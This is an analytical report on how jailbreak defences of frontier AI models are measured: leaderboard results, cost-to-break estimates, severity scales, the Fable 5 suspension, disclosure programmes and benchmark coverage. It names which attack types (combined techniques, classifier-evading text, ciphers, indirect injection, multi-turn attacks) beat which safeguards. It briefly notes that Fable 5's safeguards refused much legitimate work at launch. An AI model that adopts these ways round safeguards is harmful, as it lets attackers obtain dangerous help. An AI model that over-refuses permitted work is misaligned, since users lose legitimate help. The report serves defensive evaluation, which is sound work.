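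These results show that the defences can fail, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. In the tests of filters, they let the attack program see each filter's confidence score, which a hosted service can hide. They tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the percentages are not a ranking of the defences. Most of the filters were much smaller models than Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which they did not test.

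Nasr and colleagues see some value in filters, because they block unsophisticated attackers with few resources. But combining several filters did not stop the adapted attacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, recommends layered defences based on its own tests, in which two heavily protected models resisted every attack. The two findings are compatible, because FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance and never adapted them to a model's responses.

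### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them to work with any request. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million valid ways. Software drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, spread evenly over 23 basic strategies, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

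The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose. Outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. Running every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on the full set.

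| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The tester had not tailored the 500 combinations to any model or domain, so someone who concentrated on one model might do better. The guided combinations mostly did better in the domains where random search had already done well, which suggests that random search is a low-effort way to find out where a model is weak.

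The totals don't show that biology was an exception. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and guided search found none on Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI claims in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. That claim overstates the result if it means a universal jailbreak in each domain.

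The researchers also sent the requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many each service rejected before the model began to answer. Gemini's service rejected nearly all the biological requests and almost none of the others, which could explain why its defences held in biology but not in the other domains. Fable 5's service rejected every request in all five domains. But early rejection can't fully explain the strong results, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service let most of the chemical and explosives requests through and the model still resisted the attacks.

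The leaderboard doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This omission matters for Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked a lot of legitimate work at launch. A buyer also needs to know how often a model refuses harmless requests.

The judge also made mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The misses are probably concentrated in borderline answers, since so many attacks on Grok 4.5 reached 75%, but the true totals could still be higher. The human labels had errors too. Reviewers who rechecked 84 disputed answers without seeing the earlier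 labels changed 18 of the labels, including those on all five supposed jailbreaks of GPT-5.5.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under Version 1.0, a developer should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop the listed techniques, and any combination an attacker could readily discover, from reliably getting usable help with the five kinds of harm. FAR.AI argues that a model that fails the standard has a weakness its developer could have fixed, because other companies already run publicly described defences against these attacks. It doesn't claim that a model that meets the standard is secure.

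The argument is stronger for failures than for passes. If one tester can put together 385 universal jailbreaks from mostly public techniques, it's hard to call the safeguards adequate. But once a list of techniques becomes a standard, developers have a reason to train against it. Timm and colleagues partly welcome this, and suggest generating millions of combinations to help build safeguards. Nasr and colleagues warn that defenders shouldn't treat automated attacks as a target, since withstanding them is necessary but not sufficient. A sensible compromise would be to publish the kinds of technique and keep the test prompts private, as Gray Swan does with its own benchmarks.

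The standard leaves out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. These often work better on well-defended models but require far more resources. All the tests went through a chat interface, without tools or documents, and FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Measuring severity, meaning how much an answer would help an attacker, needs a separate test.

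### What finding nothing proves

No universal jailbreak turned up for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random draws. To see what this proves, suppose that a share p of all combinations would pass the test. The chance of drawing 1,000 and finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

If p were above 0.3%, an empty search would happen less than 5% of the time. The result therefore puts p below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because the limit is close to three divided by the number of draws.

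Even 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the search does not rule out a very large number of universal jailbreaks made from the same 67 techniques. It shows only that someone drawing combinations at random would rarely find one.

The limit also applies only to attacks sampled in the same way. It doesn't cover a technique beyond the 67 tested, a conversation that adapts to refusals or an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. It also doesn't cover the 500 guided combinations. The tester chose them deliberately, so their failure can't be used to calculate a limit on what another expert might try, but it is still useful evidence because the same 500 did so well against the other two models. Because the judge missed some real jailbreaks, p is the share of combinations that FAR.AI's test would detect, which may be smaller than the share that work.

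More draws would lower the limit slowly. Reaching 0.03% would take about 10,000 draws without a success, and the limit would still apply only to those 67 techniques.

### Cost to break

FAR.AI's main measure is the money an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. This has an advantage over a success rate, because it includes the work of searching for the attack. It also suits a comparison between companies, since an attacker whom one model refuses can move to a cheaper target. In simplified form,

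cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

Timm and colleagues calculate the cost in two ways, and the headline figures mix them. The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This method cannot be used when none are found. The $14,200 is a minimum, calculated using the rule of three in a model of a thrifty attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred.

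By the thrifty-attacker method, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest models cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok and 36 times as much as Gemini, compared with 245 and 51 times on the headline figures. The ranking doesn't change, but FAR.AI's description of the gap as "over a hundredfold" depends on the method and the domain. Its figure of $24 for cyber on Grok 4.5 also depends on the method. It appears to be an average, while the cost for the thrifty attacker is $206.

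The minimum is $14,200 in every case where the search found nothing, including biology on the two weaker models. It therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok 4.5 in biology.

A dollar figure depends on the attacker's method and the model's price as well as the defence. An attacker who skipped the first eight requests and ran the full test on every combination would pay a median of $925 for Grok 4.5 and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a company halved the price of its model, the cost to break it would also halve, even though the safeguards were the same. The calculation assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it leaves out wages and the cost of opening new accounts after the developer closes the old ones. The figures are better for comparing models in the same test than for estimating what a criminal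 would pay.

Defences can also be measured by how long experts take to break them, which doesn't depend on a company's prices. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which universal jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, though the institute still broke every system it tested. A model's capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how hard it was to break, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards. These times depend on the testers' skill, and a less skilled team might need weeks for the same job.

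### Software, experts and bounties

Automated search is the easiest method to repeat. FAR.AI can run the same 1,500 combinations on next month's model and compare the results fairly. Software can also find strange inputs. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss these, and that human testing is expensive and hard to scale.

People are still better than automated attacks at getting past an unfamiliar defence. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in their competition succeeded every time. The human figure combines the results of more than 500 people, so it doesn't compare one expert with one program. It does show that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and still fail against a large group of people. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving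 human testers full details of the defence, so that they spend their time attacking it rather than guessing how it works.

Bug bounties, such as the HackerOne programme that tested Anthropic's classifiers, bring in people and ideas that a hired team might lack, but their results are harder to interpret. If nobody claims a reward, the defence may be strong, the reward may be too small, or the best attackers may not have taken part. Fewer than half of the people invited to Anthropic's programme actively took part. The developer should therefore publish how many people tried and for how long, as Anthropic did, as well as how many succeeded.

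Outside these programmes, a company may never hear about a jailbreak someone has found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Gleave heads FAR.AI. A short list of reported jailbreaks may therefore reflect a poor reporting system as much as a good defence.

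The methods can give very different impressions of the same model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either random or guided combinations, but F5 gave it a low score of 65.35. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. These results are compatible because the testers used different attacks and probably different versions of the safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before release and that its own outside testers confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. FAR.AI tested the released model, but only with attacks written in advance.

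Results also go out of date. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in its July test, so that test could not detect such an improvement. Comparing the two models would require attacks strong enough to break at least one of them.

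## How serious is a successful jailbreak?

A success rate measures how often jailbreaks work, and a cost to break measures how hard they are to find. Neither measures how much a jailbreak would help an attacker. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic reached very different judgements about how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon found that certain prompts could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might use to break into a program) and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the issue with US officials.

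On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

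The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had not given anyone a new ability. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to demonstrate the exploit could do so, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic described the work as routine cyber defence, which Fable 5 blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

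The government published much less of its reasoning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order. Anthropic's timeline doesn't mention a refusal. But there was a reasonable case for caution. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. Amazon's examples showed what one technique had produced, but the technique may have been capable of more, and testing weaker models on the same examples can't rule that out. Anthropic, which had two weeks to review the evidence with Amazon and the government, says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Officials didn't have the results of that review on 12 June.

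On the published evidence, the jailbreak looks minor. The order also fit the problem poorly, because it restricted people by nationality and left US citizens free to use the technique. There may have been other reasons for the order. ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after public clashes over regulation and military uses of AI.

### Anthropic's severity scale

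The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity so that organisations know what to deal with first.

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

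| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
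| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other. If a jailbreak produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities but only two are real, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

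The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use.

The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others. This rule makes it harder for a developer to understate the severity of an embarrassing result, but the developer could still score the jailbreak too low for capability gain initially.

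Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when the example assumes no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw. The model's output is essentially the same in both cases, so a rating is hard to interpret without its date.

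The example also shows why an assessor needs to be able to raise the level. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, even in 2021. Its total score might therefore understate the danger of an unknown flaw in software that companies worldwide relied on.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's reported results show no capability gain and would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. That rating wouldn't independently support Anthropic's side of the dispute, because Anthropic drafted the scale after the jailbreak had led to its newest models being taken off the market. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, because an attacker gains little from a harder way to get something already available.

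An older scoring system works quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, counts how widely a jailbreak works:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models + 0.3 × share of subjects + 0.3 × average fidelity of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. These quantities are easier to measure than how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities. But they don't account for whether the attacker could have found the same information in a library, so a jailbreak that works on many models can score highly without making anyone more dangerous.

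### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, published by Tom's Hardware, calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the framework. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

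The framework rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and capability scope describe its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely somebody is to use it. Severity and likelihood are then combined into a final rating from low to critical.

| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts | 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
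| Role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | It sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating |
| Breadth or scope | A single vulnerability scores 0 | One action or target scores 0; two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign, score 3 |
| Meaning of zero gain | The finding is informational | Ordinary platform policies and security ratings should deal with it |

The ceiling, which limits the total score according to the capability gain, is probably the most useful change. With a simple sum, a jailbreak could score high because it is easy to find and use, even if it adds very little to what an attacker could already do.

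The new definition of the highest gain is easier to test, because a developer can compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. Outside researchers usually can't make this comparison because they have no access to the unguarded version. They can report what the jailbreak produced, but they may need the developer to tell them how close it came to the maximum.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell such attacks, so the jailbreak gives the attacker no new capability unless the model makes the attack better than the ones for sale.

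### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Capability gain depends on how well a model works after the jailbreak. Disguising a request can make the answer much worse, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If all jailbreaks made answers this much worse, developers could count on the loss as a further layer of protection.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this with 28 jailbreaks. Nineteen used ciphers, and the others relied on methods such as role play and prompt injection. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied them to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They used harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests, mainly of biological knowledge and reasoning, as a substitute for questions about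 biological weapons. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They then calculated

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from the ciphers, because a model can't answer a question well without decoding it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

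An attacker may do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker model used normally. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 used normally on all five tests. On four of them, it scored within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5 used normally.

Retaining ability only matters if the jailbreak also gets past the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful biology prompts to measure how often each jailbreak avoided being blocked on the three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers:

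| Jailbreak | Exchanges not blocked | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Classifier Injection v1 | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers such as Fibonacci Encoding | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Near zero | Varies widely |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is an automated attack that searches for text to mislead the classifier while leaving the question unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model can ignore this text and answer normally, which would explain the small loss in answer quality. Versions that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce answer quality further.

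The classifier may let an exchange through because the answer was harmless, so "not blocked" doesn't always mean the attacker got useful help. The accuracy scores come from short questions, whereas most serious cyberattacks involve long sequences of actions. In a preliminary test on one such task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Accuracy also tended to fall more on questions that needed more reasoning, although five tests are too few to establish the pattern.

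Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right for question answering, since at least one attack avoided the classifiers and preserved the model's ability. For long cyber operations, the loss of capability may still give some protection, but 40% in a preliminary test is not enough to rely on.

### Altered weights, hijacked agents and stolen accounts

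Anthropic's draft defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model, so attacks on the other three surfaces mostly fall outside the definition. Applying the four axes to those attacks anyway shows which kinds of harm the axes can measure.

| Case | Capability gain | What the rating would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes an open model's refusals and publishes the result | High only if existing tools can't do as much | Nobody can recall the copies |
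| A hidden instruction makes the freight assistant email last year's prices | Zero | A real theft |
| A thief uses the clerk's account to read company files | Zero | A real theft |
| A thief uses a Mythos 5 partner's account | Very high | There is no jailbreak to rate |

The altered model would probably score highly on the other three axes, since anyone could download it and use it for almost any request. Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise the level when no fix is likely soon, which suits this case. But once the model is public, it counts as an existing tool, so a later jailbreak that only matches it would have no capability gain, even though the published model remains as dangerous as before.

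The haulier who hijacks the freight assistant gets access to a file but learns nothing about hacking, so the incident correctly scores zero on a scale that measures hacking ability. A manager who saw only "CJS-0: informational" might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to fix. The Forum's advice to use ordinary security ratings therefore makes sense, and the company should judge the incident by what was taken, as Microsoft recommends.

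The axes correctly measure the danger of the stolen Mythos 5 account, but the developer has to close the account and find out how the thief got in rather than retrain a classifier.

Neither scale covers chemical or biological weapons. Assessors could apply the idea of capability gain to these areas, but they would need different baselines and experts.

### Who sets the baseline

The measured capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the baseline an assessor compares it with. That baseline might include only public software, or also other AI models in normal use, or even those models after a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. The Forum's new framework uses existing models and tools as the baseline, so someone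 still has to decide which ones to include.

If assessors count what jailbroken models can do as already available, the least protected model could determine how jailbreaks of other models are scored. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break. If an assessor counts everything a jailbroken Grok can do, a jailbreak of a better-defended model with similar abilities will score zero. That score is correct about what the second jailbreak adds, but it gives both developers less reason to fix their safeguards.

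A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. Suppose each new model's jailbreak gives attackers 10% more ability than the last public tool, and assessors consider 10% too small to matter. After eight steps, attackers' ability has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although every rating was low. Tse and colleagues raised the same problem about successive releases of open models. Assessors could address it by publishing a second rating against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

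In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit were its own, although the other three came from OpenAI and Moonshot. The tests may well be sound, but Anthropic has a strong interest in finding that weaker models can reproduce the exploit, because its product is off the market.

Government testers could provide a more independent comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities models to test before release. Anthropic says this includes early access to the safeguards, and that it will share new safeguards so the government can test them independently. Officials could then work out in advance what the unguarded model adds to existing tools, and compare reported jailbreaks with that baseline.

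### Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

A severity scale is useful only if somebody reports the jailbreak, and researchers often find reporting difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

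OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them from discussing even a fixed jailbreak elsewhere without the company's consent. Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a technique before the developer has blocked it. But a permanent ban makes it hard to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness, and keeps governments from learning how often safeguards fail and how quickly developers repair them.

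After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing an agreement. Researchers may share their findings with other affected companies, and may publish them after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think external pressure explains why this programme differs from the weapons programme better than any difference in risk does.

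They also object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, often against criteria that outsiders can't see. A company that advertises its models' resistance to attacks has a reason to grade a successful one as minor. A shared scale makes such grading easier to challenge, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, so a non-disclosure agreement can lower the severity rating of the jailbreak it covers. That is reasonable while the technique stays secret, but the score is a poor guide to how soon someone else will find it.

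Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, notify every affected developer and set a deadline after which the researcher may publish. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how such a system works. The proposal follows practice in software security, where the CERT Coordination Center has accepted reports and coordinated fixes among companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, though developers don't have to respond to those reports.

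## What does a test that covers only some surfaces show?

Success rates, costs to break and severity ratings all describe attacks that somebody has tried. A defence can do well in a careful test and still fail later against an attack the test left out. Coverage is the share of relevant surfaces and kinds of attack that a test has tried. It is hard to measure because somebody first has to list everything the test could have included.

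### An audit of public benchmarks

In May 2026, Karthik Raghu Iyer and three colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, produced such a list in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They had a language model extract every named attack from 932 research papers published since early 2023, which gave 6,366 mentions. Many were the same attack under another name. GCG, a well-known method for finding machine-optimised text, appeared under 29 different names. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 groups of attacks.

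They sorted these into a matrix with four rows and six columns. Each row is an attacker's goal: harmful output, control of the system and its tools, private information, or disruption of the service. An attack that gets a model to write malware belongs in the harmful-output row, but one that gets the model to run the malware belongs in the system-control row, because stopping it takes access limits rather than a content filter.

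Each column is a technique, which Iyer and colleagues define by the defence that would have stopped it. Obfuscation attacks, for example, would fail against a model that could decode every disguise, and indirect-injection attacks would fail against one that never mistook a document for an instruction.

The researchers then read the documentation of three large public benchmarks and marked the cells that each one tests.

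| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Control of system and tools | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Private information | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Disruption of service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

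HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to requests for harmful content. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents that read hostile text returned by their tools. HarmBench shares no cells with either agent benchmark, so the freight company could learn nothing from a perfect score on it about hidden instructions in a quotation. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, although the paper claims that none of the three benchmarks overlap. Together, the three cover six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) without the two that HarmBench covers only partly. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT added no new cells.

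Adding prompts to a benchmark would fill some of the gaps in its coverage but not all of them. One published attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A judge that reads only the answer would find nothing wrong, so a benchmark for this attack has to measure computing use and response time. Testing a model's internals often requires access to its weights or output probabilities. GCG succeeded on 69% of the AdvBench requests, while an attack that interferes with the model's choice of words as it starts to refuse succeeded on 96%. Standard benchmarks include GCG but not the more successful attack. A hosted service can withhold the access that the second attack needs, so its absence from benchmarks matters most for open models.

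### How much weight the 25% can bear

A human reviewer accepted 92.0% of a sample of 200 classifications. A stricter reviewer, who wanted the most specific label available, accepted 72%, but most of the disagreements were about fine distinctions. Two experts who sorted 115 attacks separately chose the same cell for 86.1% of them.

These checks are reassuring about how the researchers sorted the literature. They are less relevant to the 25%, which the researchers got by matching benchmarks to cells by hand. The agreement figures don't cover that separate step.

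The matrix also shows the theft of information through indirect injection as absent from the 932 papers, even though two of the benchmarks test for it. The sorting most likely placed such attacks in the row for control of the system, since an agent usually leaks data by misusing a tool. The boundaries between cells therefore depend partly on judgement, and so does any percentage based on them.

Iyer and colleagues also divide attacks into 507 types, and about 80% of these types fall in cells that the benchmarks cover. They prefer the 25% figure because the number of types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. That is a fair objection to the 80%, but the 25% doesn't measure danger either, because it gives a cell for large computing bills the same weight as one for chemical weapon instructions. Many attacks on service aren't jailbreaks in the usual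 sense, and without the row for these attacks the benchmarks cover six of 18 cells, or 33%. The map showing which cells the benchmarks miss is more useful than any of these percentages.

A benchmark may also test a covered cell only shallowly. The researchers count a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods for it or a dedicated set of tests. AgentDojo has 629 test cases, but they use only five phrasings of the injected instruction, which are unlikely to represent what a determined attacker might write.

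The audit covers only public benchmarks, so developers' private tests may fill some of the gaps. Its papers are all in English and come from one database. The database included only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in another survey, although other papers covered the techniques in the missing 18.

Public testing has grown since May. Gray Swan (2026) launched a tracker on 1 December, and most of its benchmarks cover business risks such as cybersecurity and data protection. The tracker's benchmark for indirect prompt injection belongs in a column that InjecAgent and AgentDojo already partly cover. It usefully adds newer attacks and models, but it doesn't cover a new kind of technique.

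### Comparing the matrix with the four surfaces

Iyer and colleagues do not sort attacks by the four surfaces, so the following comparison is an interpretation of their matrix rather than one of their findings.

| Column of the matrix | Surface it mostly exercises | Related attacks outside the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Input | – |
| Obfuscation | Input | – |
| Persuasion | Input for role play; human-social for false claims about identity | Deception of staff and customers |
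| Images and sound | Input or system, depending on who supplied the file | – |
| Indirect injection | System | Flaws in ordinary software, such as the login page |
| Model internals | Model | Harmful fine-tuning and poisoned training data |

On this reading, four of the six covered cells mainly test the input surface, two test the system surface, and none tests the model surface. HarmBench tests the human-social surface only where an attacker tries to persuade the model.

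Benchmarks that filled all 24 cells would still leave two surfaces largely untested. The researchers found 414 types of attack on training, including data poisoning and changes to the weights, but excluded them because they require a different threat model. The model-internals column therefore covers interference with a running model but not fine-tuning that removes its refusals before it runs.

People are missing for a different reason. The rows come from STRIDE, a checklist security engineers use to think through threats. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Iyer and colleagues drop spoofing (pretending to be someone else) and repudiation (denying something one did) because they consider neither applicable to attacks on a running model.

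That is a defensible choice for studying a model by itself, but the freight company runs more than a model. A thief who uses the clerk's password is spoofing. If the company's records can't show whether the clerk or the thief asked for an email, the clerk can't prove their innocence and the thief can deny having asked for it.

### What the resilience gap measures

A benchmark can be useful without covering much of the matrix, as long as its users know which part it covers. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, for example, measures the Resilience Gap, which is the drop in safe answers under attack. Across the 39 text models, the average share of safe answers fell by about 20 percentage points, from 79.89% to 60.07%.

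Goel and colleagues also graded the models on five levels, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept theirs.

A small gap doesn't always mean a model is safe, because the gap measures only how far the score falls under attack. A model that complied with every harmful request would have a gap of zero. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazard categories, at 6.41 points, but also the lowest score under attack, because the models had already done badly without an attack. Hate had the largest gap, at 25.71 points, but its score under attack was above average. Anyone using the gap should therefore also look at the two scores it compares.

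The benchmark tests only part of the input surface. Its text attacks were single messages that started from English prompts and used templates, such as a fictional setting, or encodings, such as a cipher or translation. It left out machine-optimised text and long conversations. Such omissions can make a large difference even within one surface. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated, single-turn attacks.

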